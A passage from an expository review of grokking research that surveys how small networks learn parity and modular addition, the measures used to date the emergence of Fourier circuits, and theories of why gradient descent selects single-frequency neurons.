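In that network, a memorizing solution hid the growing circuit. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of hidden progress where there was nothing to memorize, because their main experiments drew fresh examples at every step. Each input in their task is a string of $n$ bits, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them, known as their parity. The network has to discover which $k$ bits matter. The product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the label, even if the set is nearly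 correct.

Several kinds of network learned this task, usually after a long plateau in loss and accuracy followed by rapid improvement. Barak and colleagues found evidence against the explanation the plateau suggests, a random search that eventually succeeds. Such a search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so a few runs should finish almost immediately, but none of their million runs did. They also found that the time a run took depended heavily on its initial weights and much less on which examples it drew.

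Barak and colleagues attribute the progress to a small bias in the gradient. For example, a single ReLU neuron might have five inputs, two of which determine the label, and weights that all start at 1. With the simple loss they use to illustrate the point, an average gradient step raises each of the two relevant weights by 0.1875 times the step size and lowers each of the other three by 0.0625 times the step size. One neuron cannot compute the parity, but its gradient already differs between the relevant and irrelevant bits. They call this difference a *Fourier gap*. The gap shrinks as the number of bits grows, which makes the signal harder to pick out from random variation between batches.

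A simplified network shows why slow accumulation ends in a sudden drop. It multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each of which contains one relevant bit. The relevant weight $w$ in each sum grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the others. If $k=3$ and all three are equal,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0t}$$

where $w_0$ is the starting value. This formula diverges at time $1/w_0$. Halfway there, the weights have only doubled, but after 99% of the time they have grown a hundredfold. Barak and colleagues prove that with many bits and $k$ of at least 3, this network spends almost all of its training before convergence with an error of at least 49%, barely better than guessing. One growth law covers both the plateau and the drop, and nothing new has to happen between them.

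They also measured hidden progress directly, as the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure increased throughout the plateau, and its curve looked different when they trained the network on noise. The comparison matters because weights change during training even when there is nothing to learn.

### The circuit's share of the output

For modular addition, Fuentes and colleagues measure contribution with what may be called the circuit fraction. They subtract the average logit for each pair of inputs, since adding the same number to every logit does not change the network's probabilities. For each candidate answer $c$, they then subtract its average over all 12,769 pairs, which leaves the part of the logit, $z_c$, that varies with the inputs. A projection $P$ keeps only the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies of the finished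 network. The fraction is

$$F = \frac{\sum_c \lVert P z_c\rVert^2}{\sum_c \lVert z_c\rVert^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if all of the variation in the logits follows those ten waves, and 0 if none does. It was 0.00005 before training and 0.028 at epoch 2,400, just after the onset of generalization as Fuentes and colleagues define it. It reached 0.1 at epoch 5,400, 0.9 at epoch 11,400 and 0.97 at epoch 40,000.

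The table compares the dates for this one training run. The entry for sufficiency comes from Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, the loss when only the key frequencies remain.

| Criterion | Test | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Test loss has completed 5% of its fall | 2,390 |
| Behaviour | Half of the unseen pairs are correct | about 9,400 |
| Behaviour | Test loss has completed 95% of its fall | 9,830 |
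| Contribution | Circuit fraction reaches 0.1 | 5,400 |
| Contribution | Circuit fraction reaches 0.9 | 11,400 |
| Sufficiency | Restricted loss starts to fall | between 1,400 and 9,400 |

The circuit fraction is a share of the total variation, so its rise does not show how much the circuit itself grew. The fraction would also rise from 0.028 to 0.97 if the circuit's variation stayed constant and the rest shrank to about a thousandth of its size, from 35 times the circuit's variation to 1/31 of it. A circuit that supplies only 3% of the variation could still pick the right answer on its own, because multiplying all the logits from the key frequencies by a small positive number does not change how they rank the candidates. Nanda and colleagues did find that intermediate checkpoints generalized sooner when only the key frequencies were kept.

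Fuentes and colleagues disclose that they did not keep the original scripts for the circuit fraction and had to reconstruct them. The reconstructed scripts reproduce the values at epochs 2,400 and 40,000, which is reassuring but doesn't confirm that the original code did exactly the same thing. The definition is explicit and the checkpoints are public, so other researchers can recompute the whole curve, though it describes only one run.

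Fuentes and colleagues mainly study a geometric property that settled much earlier. An ideal multiplication of waves maps a small circle of inputs to a circle, but the trained network stretches it into an ellipse. The median distortion across the key frequencies, which is zero for a perfect circle, fell from 0.94 before training to 0.39 at epoch 1,400, then fluctuated and was 0.39 again at epoch 40,000. They do not claim that the early change helps cause the circuit. Still, this property of the finished computation was close to its final value by the end of memorization, when the key frequencies accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the logits.

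### An adding network rebuilt from a memorizing one

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) argues that the whole algorithm is largely in place by the time a network has memorized its training data. Swaroop trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the 9,409 pairs for training and the rest for validation. Some networks trained on clean data, and others on data in which between 5% and 30% of the labels were wrong. Swaroop ran each experiment from 15 random starting points and saved two checkpoints per run, one at memorization, when the network first reached 99% accuracy on its training set, and one when training ended.

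Every neuron has 97 weights for the possible values of $a$, 97 for $b$ and 97 for the possible answers. In the finished networks, most neurons have weights that follow waves of a single frequency. The input weights are nearly square waves, which switch between a high and a low value. The phase of a wave is how far it is shifted along, and the phases obey a simple rule:

$$\phi_{\text{out}} = \phi_a + \phi_b$$

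A neuron of this kind responds most strongly when $a$ and $b$ both fall on the high part of their waves, and its output wave then favours answers near $a+b$ at that frequency. A single neuron is unreliable, but over many neurons the contributions to the right answer add up and the errors tend to cancel. Swaroop proves that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of neurons increases. A hand-built network of 256 such neurons, whose input phases are random and whose output phases are set by the rule, is correct on 98.5% of pairs.

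Swaroop tests whether a trained network contains this algorithm by rebuilding the network from four numbers per neuron: the strongest frequency in the neuron's weights for $a$, and one phase from each of its three sets of weights. Ideal waves with that frequency and those phases replace all 291 of the neuron's weights, with square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs. All waves have the same height, and all biases (the constants that neurons add to their inputs) are zero.

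| Wrong training labels | Checkpoint | Accuracy of real network | Accuracy of rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Memorization | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| None | Final | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 30% | Memorization | 0.1% | 67.6% |
| 30% | Final | 0.4% | 95.8% |

These scores are averages on the validation pairs, where guessing would score about 1%. Applying the same procedure to random weights also scores about 1%, so the procedure does not make every network able to add. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network has already encoded, rather than discovering it.

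### Algorithm or ingredients?

The rebuilding procedure itself supplies part of the algorithm. It gives each neuron a single frequency, clean wave shapes, no bias and the same strength as every other neuron. The frequencies and phases come from the trained network. The hand-built network shows that random input phases work well as long as the output phases obey the rule. Swaroop's procedure does not impose this rule, and random weights fail because nothing makes them follow it. The memorizing networks must therefore have acquired at least an approximate version of the rule, which is a real finding about their weights.

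Little else at the memorization checkpoint resembles the finished algorithm. In a further experiment with three starting points, Swaroop scored each neuron by the size of its strongest frequency relative to the average size of all its frequencies. Random weights score 2 to 3. The memorizing networks averaged 2.57, and none of their neurons reached 7.5, the study's threshold for a structured neuron. The finished networks averaged 14.4, and about 233 of the 256 neurons passed. A neuron's three sets of weights had the same strongest frequency in 95% of neurons at the end but in only 16% at memorization. In the other 84%, the procedure assigned at least one set of weights a frequency that was not its strongest. The phase rule held loosely, with a correlation of 0.68 across all neurons.

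Making all neurons equally strong also improves accuracy at the memorization checkpoint. When Swaroop kept the learned wave heights and biases instead, accuracy at that checkpoint dropped from 85.2% to 55.2% for networks trained on clean labels. Across all noise levels and combinations of wave shapes, it ranged from 37% to 63%. At the final checkpoint, keeping the learned values made little difference.

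The memorizing networks thus meet the criterion for presence, but Swaroop's stronger conclusion does not follow. They contain a weak regularity spread over many neurons, and an analyst who knows the algorithm can isolate it and use it to build a network that adds. Because the result is a new network, it does not show that the original used the phases to produce any of its answers. A direct test would scramble the phase relation in the memorizing network, leave the rest of each weight vector unchanged, and check whether training accuracy falls.

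The fully trained networks with 30% wrong labels are better evidence for a hidden algorithm. They contain structured neurons, whose phases follow the rule almost exactly, with a correlation of at least 0.996. A working circuit overwhelmed by memorized wrong answers in the same network would explain their poor accuracy.

The procedure can also miss an algorithm that is plainly at work, because a failed reconstruction shows only that the weights lack one particular version of it. Networks that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU reached 99.6% validation accuracy, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8%. Their output phases either match the rule or are off by half a turn, which reverses the sign of the wave. With three other activation functions, the rebuilt networks scored 79% to 100% at memorization.

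If analysts may transform the weights freely, the claim that an algorithm is present becomes trivial. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that a random embedding with at least as many dimensions as there are numbers to add contains perfect circles under suitable projections. Nanda and colleagues' network had 128 dimensions for 113 numbers, so an analyst could have found a circle of any frequency in it before training began. Swaroop's control with random weights rules out methods this permissive, and claims that an algorithm is present need a similar control.

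Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a feature from a network's activations, also need an untrained baseline. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and sends an odd number $n$ to $3n+1$. Probes recovered a number's remainder on division by a small power of the base just as well from a random encoder (the half of the network that reads the input) as from a trained one. The last digits of the input already determine that remainder.

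A stricter test in the same study froze the encoder and trained a new decoder, the half that writes the answer, on 1,000 integers. Gradient descent had to find the useful information without being given the formula. Accuracy was 96% with a trained encoder and 27% with a random one. The trained encoder came from a network that had finished training, so the result does not show when that information appeared. Running the same test on a checkpoint from the memorization phase would show how usable the early structure is without an analyst's help.

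Measures of periodicity often rise before networks generalize, but a rise alone doesn't show when an addition algorithm appeared. In the five runs that *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes, a score for alignment with Fourier waves rose from 0.115 to about 0.62 before test accuracy jumped. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found that a related score also rose in all seven transformer runs that never grokked and in all five MLPs trained on random labels. Random labels contain no addition to learn, so the rise in those MLPs can't have come from learning an addition algorithm.

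*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes a reason why a network may contain useful structure that doesn't affect its answers. In its account, the internal representation improves slowly from early in training, while the final readout quickly fits the training examples and becomes fixed on them before the representation is good enough to generalize.

### Structures that disappear before the end

The circuit fraction, like restricted and excluded loss, uses key frequencies taken from the finished network, so it would miss an early circuit that used different frequencies. If an early checkpoint partly solved the task with frequencies 9 and 20, and training later eliminated both, restricted loss would be high and excluded loss low at that checkpoint, as they are during memorization. Poor test accuracy would not rule out such a circuit, since memorized answers can mask a circuit that works.

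There is evidence that frequencies disappear during training, but not that networks use them before they disappear. Ding and colleagues tracked every frequency in the embeddings of small networks trained on modular addition. All were present at the start, with roughly similar strengths, and typically only three to five survived. The embeddings were random at first, so a frequency's early strength is not evidence that the network used it.

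The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' network contains a sixth frequency, number 31, which the network may have once used and then dropped. Fuentes and colleagues report that its connection to the output is much weaker than those of the five key frequencies, but this would fit equally well if the network had never used it. To find out, researchers would have to remove frequency 31 at each early checkpoint and measure how much worse the network performs. They could also use Nanda and colleagues' variant of excluded loss, which removes every frequency in turn, if they examined the curve for each frequency and not just the largest value. Such turnover does occur in language models, where some attention heads perform induction early in training and later lose the ability.

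The choice of reference checkpoint also matters. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks, including one trained on modular addition, that grok and then lose the ability to generalize as training continues. A researcher who took the key frequencies from the last checkpoint of such a run might search earlier checkpoints for the wrong circuit.

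## Why does training build this algorithm, and what decides which version?

Checkpoints show some frequencies outgrowing the others while a network learns modular addition, but they do not show why gradient descent favours waves, or why runs that differ only in their random starting weights end with different frequencies. Theorists have tried to derive both from the training procedure. In the most detailed attempt so far, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, Jianliang He and colleagues at Yale University start from random weights and work out which frequency each neuron will end up with.

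### A neuron as a mixture of waves

Their network has two layers and no attention. Each neuron $m$ has one input weight $\theta_m[j]$ for every number $j$ from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is the modulus, and one output weight $\xi_m[c]$ for every possible answer $c$. It adds its input weights for $a$ and $b$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by its output weights:

$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) = \sum_m \xi_m[c]\;\sigma\big(\theta_m[a]+\theta_m[b]\big)$$

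Any list of $p$ numbers is a constant plus a sum of waves, so each neuron's weights can take the form

$$\theta[j] = \text{const} + \sum_k A_k\cos(w_k j+\varphi_k), \qquad \xi[c] = \text{const} + \sum_k B_k\cos(w_k c+\psi_k)$$

with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ as before. $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the magnitudes of frequency $k$ in the input and output weights, and $\varphi_k$ and $\psi_k$ are its phases. This step assumes nothing about the result of training, because random weights have the same form, with every frequency present. For $p=23$ there are 11 frequencies, and 44 magnitudes and phases plus two constants replace the neuron's 46 weights exactly.

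The derivation then makes four simplifying assumptions: the network trains on the complete addition table, $\sigma$ squares its input, training takes infinitely small steps (gradient flow), and the initial weights are very small. The small weights make the problem solvable. While the weights stay small, all logits are close to zero and the network gives every answer a probability of about $1/p$. The gradient for a neuron then depends only on the data and that neuron's own weights, so the neurons learn independently. Over the complete table, waves of different frequencies also average out, so the frequencies within a neuron evolve separately.

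For one frequency in one neuron, this leaves three equations. They use the misalignment $D = 2\varphi-\psi$, the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \approx 2p\,AB\cos D, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} \approx p\,A^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4B+\frac{A^2}{B}\right)\sin D$$

(He et al. print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their equations for the two phases give a plus.) Under the first two equations, both magnitudes grow when $D$ is less than 90 degrees and shrink when it is more. The third always turns $D$ towards zero, where the output phase is twice the input phase.

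The phase doubles because of squaring. The square of $\cos(w a+\varphi)+\cos(w b+\varphi)$ contains the wave $\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)$, which depends on the sum the network must compute. An output wave can match it only if its phase is also $2\varphi$. Swaroop's rule that a neuron's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases is the same condition for networks with separate weights for $a$ and $b$.

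Alignment comes early because the equations keep the product $A^2B\sin D$ constant, so the misalignment has to shrink as the magnitudes grow. If $A$ and $B$ start out equal and $R$ is the factor by which $B$ has grown, then

$$\sin D(t) = \frac{\sin D(0)}{R\,(2R^2-1)}$$

When $B$ has only doubled, the sine has already fallen to a fourteenth of its initial value. A frequency that started misaligned by 90 degrees is then misaligned by about 4 degrees, and its weights are still small enough for the approximations to hold.

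### How one frequency wins

Growth accelerates, and this is what turns a mixture of frequencies into a single one. In the simplest case the phases are already aligned and $A^2=2B^2$, a ratio that the equations preserve. The second equation becomes

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = 2p\,B^2, \qquad B(t) = \frac{B_0}{1-2p\,B_0t}$$

which is the growth law that Barak and colleagues found for parities. Suppose one frequency starts at 1 and another at 0.8, in any small unit. After 99% of the time that the stronger one needs to diverge, it has reached 100 and the other only 3.8. A lead of 25% has turned into a factor of 26, although neither frequency did anything to hold back the other.

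A frequency's growth depends on its phase as well as its magnitude. At a misalignment of 60 degrees, it initially grows half as fast as an aligned frequency, and beyond 90 degrees it shrinks until its misalignment falls below 90 degrees. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights give every frequency in each neuron a starting magnitude and misalignment, which determine the outcome.

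The paper describes the winner as the frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the smallest misalignment, but those may be two different frequencies. Its proof covers only the case in which all frequencies start with the same magnitude. In that case, with high probability, the least misaligned frequency comes to dominate, in a time that scales roughly as $\log p$ divided by the product of $p$ and the initial scale of the weights. For unequal magnitudes, the evidence comes from solving the equations numerically for many combinations of initial magnitude and misalignment. In these solutions, an advantage in one can make up for a disadvantage in the other.

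### How unreliable neurons give a reliable answer

A neuron that has settled on one frequency and aligned its phases contributes to the logit of candidate $c$ in proportion to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big]$$

Only the first term in the brackets always peaks at the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase $\varphi$ and can favour any candidate. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, these terms cancel. Summing over all frequencies as well gives

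$$\text{logit}_c \;\propto\; -1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c=a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\Big([c=2a]+[c=2b]\Big)$$

where a bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The candidates 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, score 4.75, and the other twenty score −1. The two false peaks come from the squared cosine in front of the brackets, and no amount of averaging over phases or frequencies removes them. They do no harm once the weights are large enough, because the softmax step that converts logits into probabilities magnifies the lead of the highest score. He and colleagues compare the process to majority voting.

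To check this picture, they trained a network of 512 neurons on all 529 pairs modulo 23, using ReLU instead of squaring. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 frequencies were present. The output phases were twice the input phases, the phases within each frequency group were spread almost evenly, and the neurons had similar magnitudes. In a test with 128 neurons set by hand, the loss was about $7\times10^{-15}$ with all 11 frequencies, 0.03 on average with four, and 1.64 with one. Confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing.

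A second experiment addresses the gap between the theory, which uses squaring as the activation function, and practice, which uses ReLU. The researchers trained with ReLU, then replaced it with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, $x^2$, $x^4$ and $x^8$, but fell to about chance with $x$ (4.1%) and $x^3$ (3.6%). ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and the $x$ part cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases, leaving the $|x|$ part, which is an even function like the square.

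The substitution is still imperfect. With ReLU, a neuron that starts with a single frequency also develops small components at multiples of it. In the input weights these are odd multiples, as in a square wave, which fits Swaroop's finding that trained input weights look much like square waves. Networks that use squaring often train badly, because the few neurons with the best initial phases grow so fast that the others never catch up. The equations therefore describe a network that researchers would seldom train, so much of the argument depends on the ReLU experiments.

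### From the full table to grokking

None of this involves memorization, because a network trained on the whole table has no unseen pairs. To study grokking, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs and added strong weight decay. They divide the run into three stages.

In the first stage, the network memorizes the training pairs. By about step 1,000 it has learned the pairs whose mirror image is also in the training set, such as 3 + 5 along with 5 + 3, while its accuracy on the remaining training pairs has dropped to zero. It learns those afterwards. By the end of the stage, test accuracy is around 70%, but every correct test answer belongs to a pair whose mirror image was in training. The network gets these right without generalizing, because it applies the same weights to both inputs and adds the results, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 always produce the same output. Meanwhile, the frequencies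 have been growing at different rates, and many neurons already show one strong frequency with noise from the others. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution.

In the second stage, the loss gradient keeps enlarging the weights while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and test loss drops sharply. The third stage begins at about step 10,000, when training loss is so low that weight decay dominates. The weights shrink and test accuracy rises slowly to 100%.

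In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the total size of the weights fell sharply as test loss dropped, whereas in this account it is still rising at that point. The two setups differ in architecture and in the initial scale of the weights, and either could be the reason. The three stages also have weaker support than the lottery, because He and colleagues derived their equations for the complete table and without weight decay. For grokking, they identified the stages from curves of accuracy, phase alignment, sparsity and weight size.

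### The largest margin for a given size of weights

Another kind of explanation is based on which solution is best, regardless of how training reaches it. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, start from the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer on the example where that lead is smallest. Scaling up the weights increases any positive margin, so networks should be compared with the total size of their weights held fixed. An earlier theorem shows that, as regularization becomes very weak, the network that minimizes the regularized loss approaches the largest possible margin.

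Morwani and colleagues prove that in a maximum-margin network for modular addition, every neuron has a single frequency, its phases obey the alignment rule, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. The proof assumes squaring neurons, at least $4(p-1)$ of them, and training on the complete addition table. Other weights without this structure also fit the whole table, but with a smaller margin.

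The heart of the proof is a short formula. A neuron's contribution to the average margin is proportional to

$$\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ are the strengths of frequency $j$ in its weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the answer, and the sum of all their squares is limited. Each term is a product of three strengths, so spreading the budget is wasteful. Dividing it evenly over $n$ frequencies yields $1/\sqrt n$ of what a single frequency yields, which is 71% for two and 45% for five.

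The proof depends on measuring a network's size by adding up the cubes of its neurons' norms, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. A squaring neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so the cubed measure favours neither a few strong neurons nor many weak ones. Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network modulo 71 with ordinary weight decay. The strongest frequency carried about 90% of a typical neuron's power, so the prediction nearly held there, outside the proof's assumptions.

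The theorem alone does not imply that gradient descent ever reaches this solution. He and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing that, while the weights are small, reducing the usual loss is approximately the same as increasing the average margin, so the early gradient already points towards single frequencies.

Both analyses predict that a wide network uses every frequency, as the 512-neuron network did, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five out of 56. This is probably because its neurons all share one embedding, which makes frequencies compete across the whole network. In the two-layer network, each neuron has its own input weights and can learn a frequency independently. Similarly, the theorem predicts that networks trained on the group $S_5$ use every representation except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element, but the network that Chughtai and colleagues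 analyzed used only two.

### One frequency after another

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) explains the order in which features appear in a two-layer network trained with squared-error loss from initial weights close to zero. At first all neurons are dormant, meaning their weights are too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron turns much faster than it grows, towards whatever correlates best with the network's remaining error. The paper calls this correlation the neuron's utility. Once a neuron grows large enough to affect the output, it joins the active neurons, which quickly adjust together to reduce the loss. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons turn towards the next most useful direction. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the resulting loss curve as a staircase, with plateaus while neurons turn and drops when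 they activate.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent the number $a$ by a fixed pattern of $p$ values rotated by $a$ places. They prove that the most useful direction for a squaring neuron is a single wave at the strongest frequency in the pattern. Once a group of neurons has learned that frequency, the remaining error no longer contains it, and the most useful direction becomes a wave at the next strongest frequency. The minimum wait before neurons learn a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes that minimum eight times longer.

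Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction with a modulus of 20 and a pattern of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Their formula predicts a loss of 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, 0.31 and 0 after the network learns the first, second and third frequencies. The trained network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a numerical simulation of the two-step process closely matched the course of training. However, the proof has gaps. It assumes that all the neurons for one frequency activate together, and they have shown that the process exactly matches gradient flow only for a simpler kind of network.

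This theory explains less about the usual version of the task. Researchers normally represent a number by a single 1 among zeros, and in that pattern all frequencies have the same strength. The data then give no reason to learn any frequency first, so the random initial weights determine which are learned, as in He and colleagues' analysis. In that analysis, neurons settle on frequencies independently and at the same time, whereas in Kunin and colleagues' theory they do so in sequence, because neurons that are already active change the error that the rest respond to. Much of this difference comes from the encoding, since a pattern whose frequencies differ in strength draws every dormant neuron towards the same one.

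### Lazy features and efficient circuits

The theories above focus on why the features are waves, but others focus on why generalization is late. Kumar and colleagues (2024) attribute the delay to a change from "lazy" to "rich" training. In lazy training, the network fits its training examples with features that have barely changed from their random initial state, whereas in rich training it learns features suited to the task. Larger initial weights favour lazy training, so on this view they should prolong the delay.

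Yuandong Tian's framework (2025) has three stages: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. The middle stage resembles, as He and colleagues note, the period in which their network's neurons do not affect one another. But their network began to form single-frequency neurons before it finished memorizing, whereas the lazy-to-rich account places most feature learning after memorization. Both could be right for different initial weight scales, since very small weights leave little room for a lazy regime.

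Grokking does not require a change of features. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that linear models on fixed random features can grok, with a delay proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) used fixed Fourier waves instead, on subtraction modulo 97, and the delay disappeared. The model generalized at once when it had few waves, but with more waves its best test accuracy fell, to as low as 7%. More training would not have helped, because the solution with the lowest penalized loss was wrong. In a model with 4,225 waves, switching off all but 1,089 raised accuracy from 18.5% to 100%.

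The features included the right wave in all of these experiments, so having it available was not enough. The extra waves caused the problem because they correlated with the target by chance on the training pairs. This fits the view that pruning frequencies is a real part of learning to add. However, Kam and colleagues trained only the final linear step and used a single strength of weight decay. They expect the delay to return as weight decay approaches zero.

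Nanda and colleagues had suggested that weight decay removes memorization because the Fourier circuit needs less weight. Varma and colleagues (2023) similarly explain the delay in generalization by *circuit efficiency*, the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given total size of weights. They assume that the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but takes longer to learn, so the network memorizes first and weight decay later shifts it toward the generalizing circuit.

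The same argument would explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks needed a minimum amount of data. Suppose that memorizing takes 2 units of squared weight per example and the general algorithm takes 3,000 units in total. The totals are equal at 1,500 examples, and below that number weight decay would favour memorization. Efficiency does not explain why the efficient circuit consists of waves; for that we need the margin argument and the frequency competition. Nor does it apply to networks that grok without weight decay or any other explicit penalty, unless something else in training has a similar effect.

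### Does the theory presuppose the waves it explains?

Wang, Yao and colleagues objected in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) that earlier theory assumes part of what it should explain. He et al. break the weights down into Fourier waves from the start, which they knew to do because other researchers had found such waves in trained networks. A forward explanation should derive the waves from the training data.

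For each first number $a$, Wang and colleagues start with a table of how often each second number $b$ occurs with each answer $c$. In complete addition data, each row has one nonzero entry, at $c=a+b$, so the table is $S_a/p$, where $S_a$ is the matrix that shifts a list by $a$ places. While the weights are small, these tables determine the main term of the gradient.

Shifts can be carried out in any order, or in symbols $S_aS_b = S_bS_a = S_{a+b}$. Matrices that commute in this way have a common set of eigenvectors, which are lists that each matrix only multiplies by a number. For the shift by one place, an eigenvector $q$ must satisfy

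$$q(y+1) = \omega\,q(y), \qquad \omega^p = 1$$

because $p$ shifts restore the original list. The solutions are the Fourier waves. Written in terms of them, the main part of the gradient separates into one small system per frequency:

$$\frac{d\hat u_r}{dt} \approx C\,\hat w_r\overline{\hat v_r} - \lambda\hat u_r$$

with matching equations for $\hat v_r$ and $\hat w_r$. The bar denotes the complex conjugate, $C$ is a positive constant and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. These equations contain the same accelerating growth and phase alignment as before.

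The objection is fair as a point about discovery, but it does not undermine the earlier derivation, because waves can represent any weights and He and colleagues derived the separation of frequencies from the gradient. The new approach adds a way to choose the right building blocks for a task that nobody has reverse-engineered. Wang and colleagues tried this on bitwise XOR of the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. Its tables have a different set of common eigenvectors, the Hadamard basis, made up of patterns of +1 and −1. In the trained network, neurons developed those patterns as they grew. For an operation whose tables do not commute, such as combining rearrangements in $S_5$, no full set of common eigenvectors exists, so the method would need extending.

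The analysis also gives weight decay a second role, as a threshold that each neuron has to pass. A neuron with a favourable start grows fast enough to outrun the decay, while an unfavourable start leads to weights that shrink towards zero. In a network of 2,000 neurons trained on addition modulo 113, most neurons faded and a few grew, and the growing ones had one strong frequency. A tenth of the training labels were random, and the result depended on the strength of the decay:

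| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | learned | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | learned | learned | almost all correct |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | almost all correct |
| 0.001 | not learned | not learned | not learned |

In the second row, the network memorized random labels and still learned to add. In the third row, the decay is strong enough to remove the memorized labels but not the addition algorithm, as one would expect from circuit efficiency.

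Wang and colleagues tested the frequency predictions on a much smaller network, with 50 neurons and a modulus of 7. They ran both the real training and their simplified equations from the same initial weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. This is good agreement, but the case is easy because a modulus of 7 has only three frequencies, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. They do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

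The statistics also suggest why memorization is faster at first. If $a$ is fixed, every $b$ gives a different sum, so no two correct examples that share an input also share an answer. Randomly labelled examples can share both, and those that do reinforce one another. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on randomly labelled examples initially fell faster than the loss on correct ones.

The theory doesn't readily explain why some tanh networks generalize well. The even distribution of answers cancels the simplest terms of the gradient, so learning depends on the second-order term of the network's nonlinear function, the part that behaves like a square. Tanh has no such term at zero. Wang and colleagues' tanh networks had no biases and generalized poorly, but Swaroop's had biases and generalized well. A bias moves a neuron to a part of the tanh curve that has a second-order term, which may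 explain the difference, though neither study tested this.

### One task, several finished networks

The most familiar difference between runs is in the frequencies. Under the lottery mechanism, the initial weights determine each neuron's frequency. In a wide two-layer network, a new random seed therefore changes which neurons get which frequencies, but the network still uses all of them. In a transformer with a shared embedding, only a few frequencies survive, and the seed affects which ones. For groups, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn different representations, and in a different order, from run to run.

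Some networks differ in the procedure as well. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, distinguish two. The "clock" is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, which multiplies waves in $a$ by waves in $b$. The "pizza" algorithm first adds the two points on the circle. By the identity

$$\cos\theta+\cos\varphi = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta-\varphi}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta+\varphi}{2}\right)$$

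the result contains half the sum of the angles, which a nonlinear step can double, but it also contains a factor that depends on their difference. If $a$ and $b$ lie almost opposite each other on the circle, that factor is close to zero and the signal disappears. Architecture, training settings and the random seed can all affect which procedure a network learns.

The squared cosine in He and colleagues' formula reflects this same weakness, which arises because their network uses the same input weights for both numbers. If the weights for $a$ and $b$ are separate, each neuron has two input phases, and the dependence on $a-b$ shifts by a different amount in each neuron, so it cancels when averaged over many neurons. This is consistent with Morwani and colleagues' theorem, which assumes separate weights and implies that the finished network has the same margin on every pair. Whether a network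 is weak on particular pairs can therefore depend on whether it shares input weights, even though training favours aligned single-frequency waves in both cases.

Whether clock and pizza count as two algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks which look different share one algorithm at a more abstract level. This is compatible with clock and pizza being different procedures at a finer level. The coarser description is useful for predicting what a new network will learn, but designing an ablation requires the finer one, because the two procedures differ in which input pairs the network handles weakly and which parts are worth removing.

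The optimizer can change a circuit without changing the algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They measured how many neurons carry the computation by

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

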